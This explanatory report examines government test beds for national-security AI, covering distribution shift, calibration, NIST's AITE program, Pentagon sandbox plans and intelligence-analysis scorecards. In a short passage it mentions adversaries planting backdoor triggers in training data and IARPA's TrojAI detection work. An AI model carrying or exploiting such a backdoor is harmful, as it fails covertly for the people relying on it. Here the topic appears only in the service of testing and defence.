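# Government test beds for AI in national security: standards, data sources and brittleness

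## What a test bed is and why AI systems fail outside their training data

A test bed for artificial intelligence (AI) is a controlled physical or virtual facility, with its own data, computers, procedures and scoring, where evaluators test AI systems. Governments have reason to run them for defense, intelligence and homeland security because a system can do well on its developer's data and badly on the data it receives in use. The US Air Force described a simple case in December 2021.

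### The Air Force trial

In Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then the Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described an experimental target-recognition program. The program first worked with images from one sensor, which viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program was right about 25% of the time but reported confidence of about 90%.

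Simpson gave only a rough figure ("maybe about 25 percent"), and the story doesn't give the number of images, describe the model, or report its accuracy at the original angle beyond the remark that the program performed well in perfect conditions. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles in view also changed at the same time, so readers can't tell which change caused the failure.

Shaya (2026) ran a cleaner version of the experiment in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, training networks to tell apart 40 types of civilian vehicle in images from synthetic aperture radar, which can image the ground in any weather. In one condition, every training image came from a radar looking down at 15° below the horizontal. The network correctly identified the vehicle in 88% of other images taken at that angle, but in only 54.6% at 30°, 41.0% at 45° and 22.4% at 60°. Random guessing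 would give 2.5%. Changing only the viewing angle produced a failure about as large as the one Simpson described.

### Distribution shift and brittleness

Both cases are examples of distribution shift: a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it meets in use. Its cost is a gap between two expected errors. Write P for the distribution of training-like data, Q for the distribution of data in use, and R for the model's average error on examples from one or the other. Then

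gap = R(Q) − R(P).

For Shaya's network, R(P) is 12% and R(Q) at 60° is 77.6%, so the gap is about 66 percentage points.

The formula also shows why ordinary testing misses the problem. Developers normally set aside some of their data, train on the rest, and measure error on the part they set aside. *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (Brown, Curtis and Goodwin, 2021) explains that this guards against a model that has merely memorized its training examples. Both parts come from P, however, so a bigger test set of the same kind gives a more precise estimate of R(P) but no estimate of R(Q).

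*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes several kinds of shift by what changes. In a covariate shift, the inputs change, as when a vision model trained on daytime images is used at night. In a label shift, the categories look the same but become more or less common. For example, decoys might start to outnumber real launchers. In a concept shift, the inputs stay the same but the right answer changes. This would happen if an army began to move missiles in ordinary civilian trucks, and better image quality would not help.

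A person who knows a truck from the side can usually recognize it from above, but a change of angle or scenery can sharply reduce a network's accuracy. This is partly because networks use whatever separates the categories in the training data, including features that have nothing to do with the object, called shortcuts. When Shaya blanked the vehicle out of every training and test image, the network still named the right type 63.3% of the time, using only the ground around the vehicle. When the test images came from new scenes, accuracy on whole images fell from 96.8% to 22.8%. A network given only the vehicle, with the surroundings blanked out, scored 30.8% on the new scenes, so the background was now lowering accuracy. Most of the loss is still unexplained, since 30.8% is also a poor score.

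Brittleness is a sharp loss of performance when conditions differ slightly from those a system was trained on. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator whose 2020 report Defense One quoted, describes it as a failure to generalize "outside a narrow set of assumptions". The Air Force trial is a common example, but it changed both the sensors and the viewing angle, from oblique to nearly vertical. That is a bigger change than the "subtle tweak" Defense One described. The trial is therefore better evidence that unfamiliar data cause failures than that small changes do.

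In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) doubts both that AI systems work very well within some boundary and that they break readily outside it, as the word "brittle" implies. To test the second claim, Lohn degraded a thousand photographs in ten ways, such as blur, noise and darkening, at ten strengths each, and ran five standard image classifiers on them. Accuracy mostly declined gradually as the images got worse, although some drops were sudden.

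This correction is useful but limited. Blur and noise remove information, so any observer does worse, whereas an overhead view of a missile has plenty of information in an unfamiliar arrangement. In Shaya's data, how steeply performance falls depends on the starting angle. An extra 15° lowered performance by about 33 points for the network trained at 15° and about 17 points for the one trained at 30°. The images come only in 15° steps, so how performance changes within a step is unknown.

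A model can fall far short of aviation reliability standards even if it isn't brittle. Lohn notes that the best image classifiers of 2020 failed more than once in a hundred uses, even on familiar data. A system that processed ten images a second would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to meet the loosest failure rate in Lohn's table of aviation standards, one failure in a thousand hours.

### Calibration

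Simpson found the 90% more worrying than the 25%. The trouble is one of calibration, the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. In a well-calibrated system, of all the answers that come with 90% confidence, 90% are correct. An operator who trusted the Air Force program's figure would have expected about ten mistakes in a hundred identifications, and would have got about seventy-five. (Simpson's wording leaves open whether 90% was the program's average confidence or the share of cases in which it was sure. Either way the number was useless as a warning.)

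Good calibration would make low accuracy much less dangerous, because the system could hand doubtful cases to a human analyst. But distribution shift tends to worsen calibration as well as accuracy. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) reports experiments on classifiers that can abstain when their confidence is low, including some on photographs with five levels of artificial corruption and others on cancer detection with images from a different hospital system. As the shift grew, abstaining no longer picked out the hard cases, and the classifiers became "over-confidently wrong".

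A network can also fail when its reference library has gaps. Shaya gave a network images of 30 vehicle types at both 15° and 60°, and of ten other types at 15° only. At 60°, it recognized those ten just 9% of the time, worse than if it had seen no vehicles at that angle, and it labeled 89.5% of their images as one of the 30 types it had seen at 60°. Shaya calls these confident misidentifications, though the experiment counted labels, not confidence scores. Shaya suggests a remedy that doesn't depend on the model's confidence. The operator always knows the radar's angle, so a simple rule can send an image to an analyst whenever the nearest reference image is too many degrees away.

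### Why national security makes it harder

A company that builds driverless cars can respond to a failure by collecting more data, but this is harder for a military. Defense One notes that it is easier to photograph pedestrians from every side than Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles. A military may also have many overhead images but very few of any other kind, because only overhead images were useful on the battlefield. Classification limits the data further, since an agency with the right images may not be allowed to give them to the contractor that needs them. Simpson blamed the trial's result on "the wrong training data". Researchers have directly tested whether data from several sources would have prevented it.

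Conditions also change over time. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a National Academies study for the Air Force, lists dirt on a sensor, slow changes in a landscape and updates to a sensor's software as causes of distribution shift. It adds that models cannot reliably detect when their inputs are unfamiliar.

Unlike snow, as Lohn points out, an adversary will deliberately try to defeat a classifier. Adversaries will use camouflage, concealment and decoys, and will change them once they stop working, so R(Q) today may be a poor guide to R(Q) next year. An adversary who can reach the training data can also plant a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes the model fail only when a chosen trigger appears. The National Academies committee considers it intractable to test for every possible trigger. It also thinks that ordinary weaknesses in software and networks may be a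 greater risk than more exotic attacks.

Testers usually handle a large range of conditions by testing a sample of them. For example, they measure an aircraft at some speeds and altitudes and infer its behavior in between. The Pentagon's developmental-testing office explains in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that this inference needs a theory of how performance varies between test points, and machine learning has no such theory. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) therefore treats comprehensive testing as no longer feasible for many AI components.

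### What a test bed adds

The U.S. Senate's *TEST AI Act of 2025*, a bill that has not become law, defines a test bed as a facility or mechanism equipped for "rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing" of a technology's functionality, performance and security. Classified data limit transparency and replication, because only people with clearance can see how a test went or repeat it.

People often use "test bed" interchangeably with "benchmark," "test range" and "sandbox." A benchmark is a set of data with a scoring rule, usually public, that developers can run for themselves. A test bed may contain benchmarks, but it also has staff, computers and control over who sees what. A test range is a stretch of land, sea or airspace for trying whole pieces of equipment. The Air Force set up the Air Force Test Center, which belongs to that tradition, in 1951 to bring the testing of aircraft, missiles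 and other systems under one organization, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023). A sandbox is an isolated computing environment where software can run without affecting anything outside, but it doesn't by itself measure how the software performs.

The procedure in a test bed depends on who holds the data. Brown and colleagues, at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded research center, describe two workable arrangements. The evaluator can send the developer test inputs without the answers and score the outputs, or the developer can give the model to the evaluator to run privately. The second arrangement lets the evaluator reuse the data. Once a developer has seen test data, they are no longer a fair test, because the developer can tune the next version to them.

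Brown and colleagues propose that evaluators test a system on data like the developer's and also on data from new sensors, new threats and new environments, then plot its performance against distance from the training data. This would produce a curve instead of a single score and show whether performance falls suddenly or gradually. Choosing the measure of distance is the hard part. The angle of rotation works for a rotated image, but someone would have to invent a measure for a new kind of missile launcher.

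Sequestered data are test data that evaluators withhold from developers so that no one can train or tune a model on them. They protect against contamination, the presence of test data in a model's training data, which inflates its score. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires similar data, which it calls "independent test datasets". Developers do not receive these datasets, which share no examples with the other datasets and must include examples from outside the training distribution. Confusingly, the manual uses "test datasets" for data that both developers and testers receive. The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until procedures for testing them mature.

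### The vocabulary of military testing

Test and evaluation (T&E) is the military's process of testing a system and judging from the results whether it is fit for use. Developmental testing looks for faults and checks that the system meets its specification while engineers are still building it. Title 10 of the U.S. Code defines operational testing as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for combat when typical military users operate it. Under the same law, the Pentagon's director of operational testing may advise on developmental testing but may not run it.

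The longer acronym TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it serves its purpose. The Air Force program shows how a system could pass the first and fail the second. It might well have passed verification against a specification that mentioned only the oblique sensor, but it would still have been useless to a unit whose sensor looked straight down. A test bed can catch this problem if someone thinks to include the second sensor, though it cannot easily reproduce the tired crew, bad radio link or enemy of a real operation.

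There are four main views on how governments should assure AI for these uses. The first is that governments should have a shared test bed, where many agencies can try many developers' systems on data the developers have never seen. Supporters of standards want requirements for data, design, documentation and testing at every stage of development, so that fewer faults remain by the final test. Others favor testing under the conditions of use, with real operators, real equipment and someone playing the enemy. The last view is that the military should field systems quickly and learn from their performance in service, because delay also does harm and no test will cover everything. These views can be combined, and many people hold more than one. In its manual, for example, the Pentagon asks for sequestered data, operational tests and further testing after a system enters service.

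## The case for a shared government test bed

An agency that wants to buy an AI system can trust the vendor's figures or test the system itself. Supporters of a shared test bed think both options are poor. The vendor chose its own test data and could have tuned the model to that data. An agency that runs its own tests needs specialists, computers, secure storage and a supply of fresh data, and the next agency to buy a similar system has to duplicate them.

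The wish for a neutral host comes partly from experience with vendors. Researchers at the Department of Energy's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, who test commercial security software for the US Navy, met a few dozen companies to discuss how their products worked. *What Clinical Trials Can Teach Us about the Development of More Resilient AI* (Begoli, Bridges and colleagues, 2021) recounts that the companies explained their methods willingly, but sales pitches made the discussions less clear, so the team ran experiments. Begoli and colleagues want the government to act as an "honest broker" that sets the standards, hosts contests between rival products and protects each company's intellectual property.

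A neutral host can also put every model through the same test. Figures that vendors report separately are hard to compare because the choice of data can affect a score more than the choice of model. Shaya's radar network scored 88% or 22.4% depending only on the viewing angle. If two vendors had offered that same network and each quoted one of those figures, a buyer might have paid more for the one with the higher score.

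The government also holds data that vendors can't get. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told the House Armed Services Committee in May that the department has "operational data at scale" and live environments for testing, which no private company can replicate. Stanley was describing the department's partnership with industry, not arguing for a test bed, but such data would also be useful in a test bed because vendors can't have trained their models on data they have never held.

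The argument about money is simple arithmetic. Suppose that n agencies each need a facility with a fixed cost F for computers, software, security and staff, and that agency i also spends Dᵢ on its own data and test design. Then

separate facilities = nF + (D₁ + … + Dₙ)

shared facility = F + (D₁ + … + Dₙ)

and sharing saves (n − 1)F. The real saving is smaller, since a shared facility would have to be bigger than any of the separate ones. Sharing also does nothing to reduce the D terms, and for rare missiles under camouflage the data may be most of the bill.

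### The Commission's and Huang's proposals

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created to advise on AI and defense, published its final report in 2021. The report's chapter *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* argues that the methods for testing older systems can't show whether AI will perform as intended, and that agencies lack common metrics for deciding how far to trust it. NSCAI asked the Pentagon to make testing tools more readily available across the department, to test continuously, and to update or create "live, virtual, and constructive test ranges" for AI. (A live exercise puts real people in real equipment, a virtual one puts real people in simulators, and a constructive one simulates both.) It also wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement science, to provide metrics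 and tools and update them regularly. These recommendations describe shared tools and metrics spread over many sites more than a single facility.

In *Creating an AI Testbed for Government* (2022), Tina Huang, then a policy program manager at Stanford, proposed a single facility to test the AI that federal agencies buy to provide services to the public. The examples are all civilian: software that finds people who qualify for Social Security benefits, a chatbot for student loans, and a virtual guide for national parks. The proposal does not cover defense and intelligence systems, though most of the reasoning would apply to them.

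Huang would put the test bed at NIST, because NIST already runs test beds for other technologies. The General Services Administration, which helps other agencies buy and adopt technology, would lend specialists from its AI center. Lawyers, economists, ethicists and anthropologists would work alongside the engineers. An agency would submit a model with a packet of information on the model's purpose and designer, where and when the developer got the training data, which groups of people the model affects, and any proxies it uses for success. The test bed's staff would design a test for that model, then write a report card with the results, the method and the reasons for it, the ways the model could malfunction, and advice on how to monitor it in service.

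Two of Huang's examples show why an outside tester might catch what a developer misses. Medical software for detecting collapsed lungs was highly accurate at one hospital site but less accurate at a second, which had different patients. This is ordinary distribution shift, and a tester with data from the second site would have found it. Amazon's experimental hiring algorithm marked down applications that contained the word "women". Huang calls this brittleness, using the word more loosely than most engineers do. The algorithm had closely learned Amazon's past hiring decisions, so it would probably have scored well on more test data of the same kind. Finding the problem required asking a different question about the algorithm, which is the best argument for involving lawyers and anthropologists, as Huang proposes.

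Huang gives no cost or budget for the test bed and doesn't say whether a bad report card would stop an agency from using a model or would only be advisory.

### Testing cyber defenses like medicines

Begoli and colleagues are firmer on that point and want policy to require testing. Their subject is AI that protects computer networks, for example by recognizing malicious software, and they borrow their scheme from vaccine trials. It has four phases:

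1. Experts examine the design and run small tests to decide whether the idea could work at all.
2. Testers try the product in a laboratory on a larger number of malicious and harmless programs, and with well-known tricks for fooling AI.
3. Testers run it at full scale in something close to a working network, with a mix of threats that matches the mix in the outside world.
4. Customers use the product while someone monitors it, and the vendor may have to recall it if it fails.

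A test bed could handle the second phase and much of the third. The Oak Ridge team had already done similar work for the Navy. In one contest, antivirus products had to sort 100,000 files while an automated system recorded how much processing power, memory and bandwidth they used. In another, testers launched hundreds of staged attacks on a network with simulated users to see which monitoring tools detected them. Begoli and colleagues give no scores from these contests. They value the contests for helping buyers see gaps that no product on the market covers and choose products with complementary strengths. The vendors also got feedback they could use to improve their tools.

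The team had not yet run a pilot on a real network. For the pilot, they propose using honeypots, which are decoy computers without defenses, as the equivalent of a placebo. Each honeypot would sit beside an almost identical protected machine, and the difference in successful attacks would measure how well the protection works. This comparison is weaker than a vaccine trial because an attacker, unlike a virus, can choose targets based on their defenses. An attacker may well go for an undefended machine, or suspect a trap and leave it alone.

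Begoli and colleagues acknowledge other limits. No test can rule out every attack, because nobody has a list of all possible attacks. Recalls are difficult when a customer has a long contract with the vendor, and companies dislike sharing data about their own networks, which makes the last phase hard to run.

### Earlier facilities

NIST had worked on shared testing long before its current program, much of it with video. In 2016 it began work on ACE, a single test bed for comparing and adjusting programs that analyze video for police and other emergency services. Such a program might alert a guard when a fight starts on camera. According to Route Fifty's *NIST tackles video analytics for public safety* (2021), the hard part was finding suitable test videos, because footage that identifies people can't be used for privacy reasons. For another evaluation, NIST (2019) invited software that could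 find 37 kinds of activity in long videos. It planned to run the entries on its own hardware against sequestered data and post the scores on a public leaderboard.

Other projects dealt with deliberate attacks. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran a program called TrojAI on detecting backdoors in AI models. Research teams built detectors, and a NIST server tested them on models the teams had not seen, some clean and some with a backdoor. NIST's Dioptra is free software that lets testers attack a model on their own computers and measure how much its performance drops. It provides shared tools but no shared host, so it can't by itself keep test data from a developer.

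The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, set up GARD to evaluate attacks on AI and defenses against them. Begoli and colleagues liked that the government acts as host while outside researchers supply the methods. DARPA released a public set of GARD tools around the start of 2022, but Huang thought it was too early to know how effective they would be.

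### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

The AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which NIST (2026) announced on July 27, 2026, is the closest thing to a shared government test bed now in operation. It isn't a national security facility. Participation is voluntary and open to anyone who accepts the rules, NIST publishes the results, and the first three tests concern quantum devices, the human genome and public safety. Its procedure is still the best example of what supporters have in mind.

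Organizations can take part as data providers or model providers. A data provider submits a dataset that nobody else can get, along with a task to perform on it, and receives measurements of how well good models do at that task. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on data that none of them trained on. In its road map for the program, NIST (2026) says it will at first choose data providers by how easy their tests are to add and how much impact they would have, while models will go into a queue.

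The public safety test is the closest to a security use. Its dataset, which NIST calls Gumby, consists of still frames from scripted videos, mostly filmed at a distance. Human annotators watched and labeled the videos. In the test's specification, NIST (2026) describes 9,000 frames divided into 3,000 trials of three. The model receives each trial's frames in chronological order with a fixed prompt, and must answer yes or no to whether they give evidence of a public safety event.

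NIST then compares the answers with the labels and works out two error rates. M is the share of real events that the model missed, and A is the share of uneventful trials in which it raised a false alarm. NIST sets the cost of a miss at 1 and of a false alarm at 20, and assumes that events occur in 1% of cases. So

raw cost = 1 × 0.01 × M + 20 × 0.99 × A = 0.01M + 19.8A.

A model that always answered "no" would miss everything, raise no alarms and have a raw cost of 0.01. NIST's final metric divides each model's raw cost by 0.01, which gives a normalized cost of M + 1,980A and a score of 1 for the always-"no" model.

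These weights are surprising. A dispatcher who checks three frames because of a false alarm loses a few seconds, but someone may die if nobody notices a real event. An agency that guards a base would probably want to penalize a miss more than a false alarm.

Each score also comes with a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method called bootstrapping. The evaluator draws a new set of trials at random from the original ones, with some repeated and others left out, and recalculates the score. After many repetitions, the interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the recalculated scores. It shows how much the score depends on which trials happened to be in the test, but not how the model would do on a different kind of video.

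AITE launched with results from only one model, "Example Model 1", which NIST's *AITE Overview* describes as an open-source model from fall 2025. The table compares its scores, taken from NIST's *AITE Test Results*, with what a model could score without looking at the images. Lower is better in every row.

| Test | Trials | Score (95% interval) | Score without looking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantum dot control | 641 | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) | 0.22 or less |
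| Human genome variant curation | 10,000 | 0.5606 (0.5492 to 0.5721) | 0.5 |
| Public safety event recognition | 3,000 | 0.0688 (0.0309 to 0.104) | 0.01 (raw) or 1 (normalized) |

The quantum test uses images of measurements on quantum dots, tiny structures that can trap single electrons. The model must give a probability for each of three states: no dot, one dot or two. NIST (2026) scores the answers by mean squared error. Four experts checked the labels. A model that always gave each state a probability of one third would have an error of at most ((2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)²)/3, or about 0.22, so the example model did worse than a fixed answer.

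The example model also did worse than chance on the genome test, in which a model looks at an image of DNA sequencing data and decides whether a list of genetic variants is entirely correct. NIST (2026) scored the test by averaging the two error rates, so random guessing would score 0.5. Reversing all the model's answers would have improved its score to about 0.44. NIST deliberately picked difficult regions of the genome, which might explain a score near 0.5 but not one reliably above it.

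NIST published the public safety score with an interval and three significant figures, but doesn't specify on its results page whether the score is raw or normalized, so a reader can't be sure whether the model is any good. If the score is normalized, the model missed about 7% of events and raised no false alarms, since even one false alarm in 3,000 trials would have added at least 0.66. If it is raw, the model did about seven times worse than one that never raised the alarm.

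NIST planned to begin evaluations in August 2026. On August 14, the results page still listed only the example model, and no later scores seem to have appeared. So far, AITE has shown that NIST can move data and a model through its system, but it hasn't given buyers a comparison between two models.

NIST plans a much larger test bed, built in four phases. In the first, it will accept a very limited number of new tests and models while it works out how to deal with outside partners. It will then widen the variety of tests, accept much larger numbers of tests and models, and finally keep growing as needs change. None of the phases has a date. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tasks, full automation, and enough security to hold controlled unclassified information (government information that is sensitive but not secret). It already promises, in the questions and answers of its *AI Technology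 Evaluation (AITE)*, to protect submissions as if they were controlled unclassified information. NIST aims to host agencies' real operational data later, but the plan does not include classified data.

NIST's own documents on AITE are about performance, and each test has its own metric. The program is therefore not well described as safety analysis with a "universal rubric", as Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) presented it. The government tests the most advanced models for safety before release under separate agreements between their developers and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

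AITE's rules would also need changes before a defense agency could adopt them. NIST names the organizations that submit models and posts their results, so a vendor that expects a poor score has good reason not to submit. A public score for a military system could also help an adversary learn where the system fails. Withheld data lose some of their value if developers can submit repeatedly, because they can tune a model to its scores without seeing the data. New datasets solve that problem, but they cost money.

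### The Pentagon's plans

The Pentagon has two projects that might have supplied a military equivalent. One is the "AI and Autonomous Systems Virtual Proving Ground" at the Department of Defense, which the White House called for in its AI Action Plan in July 2025. According to DefenseScoop's *Trump eyes new Pentagon-led 'proving ground' in much-anticipated AI action plan* (2025), the work was to start with a study of the technical, geographic, security and resource requirements. The plan didn't explicitly assign the job to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump's sprawling artificial intelligence 'Action Plan'* pointed out that the plan recommends actions but doesn't order them. Its reporter couldn't tell whether the proving ground would be a simulation, as "virtual" implies, or a physical site, as the mention of geography suggests.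 No public report since then seems to show that the Pentagon has set it up.

The other project is a task force on AI sandboxes, under the head of the Chief Digital and AI Office. It is required by Section 1534 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1534 ("Digital sandbox environments for artificial intelligence")* (2025), set deadlines of April 1, 2026 for creating the task force and August 1 for briefing Congress. The task force ends in 2030. Its members must list what the department's users need, take stock of existing sandboxes, match the sandboxes to those needs, and negotiate joint licenses. They must also look for ways to speed up the security approvals that new software needs before it can run on military systems.

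There is no public sign that the task force has been formed or has briefed Congress, although both could have happened without an announcement. In May 2026 Andrew Mapes of the Chief Digital and AI Office told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the office was concentrating on the defense secretary's AI strategy and the national action plan. The proving ground is part of that action plan, so the office may still plan to work on it.

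Even when finished, the sandboxes would not be a full test bed. Congress wants them mainly so that staff at every skill level can experiment with AI and get used to it. Evaluation is one of several permitted uses, and the section doesn't require withheld data, common scoring or an independent judge. Section 1533 of the same act comes closer, since it requires a team from across the department to write a framework for assessing AI, with performance standards and testing procedures, according to the Congressional Research Service's (2026) summary. The framework would give the Pentagon common rules for testing AI but not a place to apply them.

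Others are pressing for more shared testing resources. The Pentagon's office for operational testing, DOT&E, wants lasting facilities, shared across the department, for testing weapons of all kinds. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* urges the Chief Digital and AI Office to replace vendor-led pilot projects with a formal program and a central store of benchmarks.

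### Can one facility suit every use?

Agencies can share a test facility without sharing a test. A missile classifier, a translation tool and a network monitor have so little in common that a single test for all of them would be useless, and Huang agrees that a "one-size-fits-all approach will not work". AITE already runs different tests in a shared facility on a small scale. One of its three tests requires probabilities and the other two require yes-or-no decisions. Each has its own metric, but all three use the same host, rules for participants, method for measuring uncertainty and results page. An agency that disliked the weights in the public safety test could have NIST rescore the same answers with different weights, at almost no cost.

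This reply is right about infrastructure, but it gives up some of the other advantages of a shared test bed. Huang's staff would design a new test for each model, so two report cards might have no comparable scores, and a buyer couldn't use them to choose between rival products. AITE keeps its scores comparable by fixing the test for each dataset and running every model on it. Two agencies that want to compare missile classifiers would therefore have to agree on one dataset, and they may not want to if one flies drones and the other relies on satellites. The more the tests differ, the more of the total cost goes into data and test design, and sharing a test bed doesn't reduce those costs.

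Secrecy reduces the savings further. A facility that held data at several levels of classification would need separate computers and cleared staff for each level, so it would pay part of the fixed cost several times. Agencies that refuse to show each other their data would share only the building and the software. The financial case is therefore probably stronger for Huang's civilian services than for intelligence work. But the case for an independent tester is at least as strong in intelligence work, because outsiders have fewer chances to notice a failure.

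NIST warns that, with so few datasets, AITE's scores "should not be expected to be similar" on new data and tasks. It hopes that some generalization will be possible with many datasets. Those who prefer to test each system under its own mission's conditions would say that an agency can't wait for that. A test bed also receives a model after the developer has collected the data and made the main design choices. Testing there could have revealed that the Air Force's program had learned from the wrong images, but only after the Air Force had paid for it.

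## The case for standards at every stage of development

Supporters of standards want to set a separate standard for each stage of a model's development, to catch faults before the model reaches a test bed. They would still keep the final test.

In *Artificial Intelligence Strategies for National Security and Safety Standards*, Blasch, Sung and colleagues (2019) argued for standards at every stage of developing AI for intelligence work. Three of the five worked for the Air Force, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the Defense Intelligence Agency. They split the life of an AI system into five stages: data collection and processing, models and algorithms, verification and validation, operations and monitoring, and the final decision or prediction. At each stage they ask how the system works, what can go wrong, which standards apply, how to measure or show the result, and what limitations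 remain. For data, they ask what the algorithm trained on and what a user would want to know about it. For operations, they ask what an adversary could do to the system and what the consequences would be.

Blasch and colleagues present these as open questions for future work, without thresholds that a system could fail to meet. They then turn to the standards that intelligence agencies already apply to their own staff, which are closer to a set of rules.

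### Rules for human analysts, applied to machines

Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets the standards US intelligence agencies use to write and judge analysis. It stems from a law Congress passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which required analysis to be timely, objective, independent of politics and based on all available sources. Blasch and colleagues want to hold machine output to the same standards. If an agency wouldn't accept an analyst's report that lacks sources or a statement of confidence, it has little reason to accept such a report from a machine.

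The directive has nine standards. The table gives a short name for each and what it would require of an AI system.

| Standard | What the system or its documents should provide |
| --- | --- |
| Sourcing | Where the data came from, why the developer chose them, who labeled them and how, and which data most affected the result |
| Uncertainty | How likely the result is, how much confidence it deserves, and the causes of doubt |
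| Distinguishing | A clear line between the evidence and the assumptions or judgments built on it |
| Alternatives | Other plausible answers that the model considered |
| Customer relevance | Information that bears on the user's task, and its implications |
| Logical argumentation | An explanation of the result that a person can follow |
| Consistency | Earlier results on the same topic, and the reasons for any change |
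| Accuracy | Performance figures, and how the developer keeps the model accurate as data change |
| Visualization | Maps, timelines or graphs where they make the result clearer |

Standards for sourcing bear most directly on brittleness. A human analyst has to describe a source's accuracy, timeliness, access, motives and possible deception. This requirement doesn't carry over exactly to AI, because an analyst's source supports one judgment, whereas training data affect every answer a model gives. The image a model analyzes is also a source. The Air Force's target-recognition program failed when its training images and the images it analyzed in use came from different sensors, so a source statement that covered only one of the two sets would not have revealed the mismatch.

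Blasch and colleagues suggest reporting uncertainty in a sentence with a fixed form that gives the result, its probability, its sources and a percentage for confidence in the judgment. The probability could come from a scale that analysts use, on which "very likely" means 80 to 95% and "unlikely" means 20 to 45%. The Air Force program might have reported, "This is very likely a missile, based on training images from one sensor at an oblique angle." That sentence would have met the standard's form but misled its reader, because the program was right about a quarter of the time, which is "unlikely" on that scale. The part about the training images would have been more useful than the probability, because it states a fact about the data and doesn't depend on the program's calibration.

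The standard on alternatives has a similar weakness. If an image is blurred, an analyst can use a classifier's second and third guesses to decide what else to check for. But the guesses all come from the same model, so if it has no category for decoys, "decoy" will never be among them.

Blasch and colleagues would put much of this information on a product label, like the nutrition label on food. They draw on several kinds of document that other researchers recently proposed. A datasheet records how and why someone collected a dataset. A model card states what a model is for, so that people don't use it for something else. A factsheet covers the purpose, performance, safety and security of a whole AI service.

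### The Multisource AI Scorecard Table

Blasch, Sung and Nguyen (2021), in *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation*, turned the nine standards into a checklist. A system gets 0 (poor), 1 (fair), 2 (good) or 3 (excellent) on each standard, for a maximum of 27. They used it to score three existing tools.

One tool links typed chat messages about a site to the moving objects in a video of it. It scored 0 on alternatives because it offers none. Blasch and colleagues considered this acceptable, since people who monitor a site in real time have little time to weigh options. Another tool, WATCHMAN, searches and analyzes years of material about a region from over 30 sources, including manuals, social media and emails. It scored 3 on alternatives because it presents its top 20 assessments. In total, the chat-to-video tool scored 17 and WATCHMAN scored 25. The remaining tool, which looks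 for patterns of activity in intelligence reports, did poorly on alternatives, and Blasch and colleagues thought this might rule it out for some users.

The chat-to-video tool and WATCHMAN, which has more than 30 sources, both scored 3 on sourcing. The score reflects whether users can learn how credible and relevant the sources are. It doesn't reflect how many sources there are or whether they have different faults, so a buyer can't tell from it whether a tool depends on a single source.

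Counting sources wouldn't fix this. A news story, a social media post that links to it and an email that quotes it would count as three sources, but if the story is wrong, so are the other two. WATCHMAN's 30 sources are also what it searches while in use, and their number doesn't measure how varied its models' training data was.

Adding up the scores also hides differences on individual criteria. The chat-to-video tool beat WATCHMAN on accuracy, 3 to 2, despite its much lower total. A buyer who mainly wanted correct answers might have chosen the wrong tool based on the total.

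Blasch and colleagues call these scores "notional". They based them on user tests that others had published and ran no new ones. They also don't give detailed rules for telling a 2 from a 3. Blasch was the lead author of a paper they cite on WATCHMAN's design. The scores are best read as a demonstration of how to fill in the form. Even so, they suggest that a new user could reasonably trust a tool if someone had certified most of its ratings. A later study tested part of this claim.

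### More trust, but no clear gain in performance

For *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (2023), Salehi, Ba and colleagues, including Blasch and Sung, recruited 177 experts: 152 airport security officers and 25 DHS intelligence analysts. They built two versions of each of two test environments. The full version supplied the information that the scorecard rewards, and the bare version worked more like a black box.

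In one environment, Facewise, officers decided whether an identity photo and a checkpoint photo showed the same person. They gave their own judgment, saw the program's answer and could then change their minds. Half of the 80 pairs were easy. The rest were hard, and most of those came from a database of siblings. The full version also showed the program's confidence and had a page on its training data and method.

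The other environment, READIT, grouped and summarized news and other reports. Analysts had about an hour to find the cause of a terrorist threat in a fictional city and write a 250-word report, which four researchers graded against the known answer.

The participants then rated the systems. In this study, each of the nine standards was scored from 1 to 4, so totals range from 9 to 36. The trust scale runs from 1 to 7.

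| Average result | Facewise, full | Facewise, bare | READIT, full | READIT, bare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scorecard total | 26.5 | 21.0 | 27.8 | 19.9 |
| Trust (12-item questionnaire) | 4.62 | 4.18 | 5.11 | 4.42 |
| Trust (15-item questionnaire) | 4.26 | 4.00 | 4.57 | 3.73 |
| Performance | 77% correct | 75% correct | grade of 2.82 | grade of 3.33 |

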